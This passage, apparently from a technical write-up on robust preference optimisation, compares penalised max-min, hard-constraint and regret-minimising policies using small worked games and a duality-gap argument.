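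On the same data, the penalised game produces a much less cautious policy than the hard constraint. With $\beta = \sqrt{N}/2 = 1.58$, its max-min policy gives A 97% of the time. Much of the over-pessimism in this example therefore comes from the hard constraint. A penalty weight that grows with the amount of data removes that part without changing the objective to regret.

Minimising regret also loses the protection that the relative value provides. Suppose the earlier game has a third answer, C, that nobody has compared, and that unlimited comparisons of A and B have shown that A's reward is 0.69 and B's is −0.69. C's reward may lie anywhere between −3 and 3. The reference gives C 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B. The max-min policy keeps C at 1% and gives A otherwise. The regret-minimising policy does not depend on the reference, and it gives C 38% of the time because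 C might be much better than A. If C's reward is −3, this policy's expected reward is 0.70 below the reference's.

For language, most uncompared responses are nonsense, so C will usually be bad. Wang and colleagues prove that their solution approaches the uniform policy as $\delta$ grows, which over all possible texts would produce random tokens. The solution of the penalised game approaches the reference policy in the corresponding limit of small β. In practice, Wang and colleagues' algorithm estimates the inner maximum from sampled responses, which excludes nonsense as long as the policy rarely produces it. But the estimate also misses high-scoring responses that the policy never samples, so it can understate the regret, much as an undertrained adversary overstates the worst-case value.

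Alternating training would not help solve the regret problem, and the duality gap could not be used to tell when the problem was solved. In the two-answer game with no comparisons, the lowest possible worst-case regret is 1.5, which the reference policy achieves. If the adversary commits to a reward first, the policy can always reach zero regret. The values of the two orders of play therefore differ by 1.5, so every pair of policy and reward has a duality gap of at least 1.5, even when the policy is optimal.
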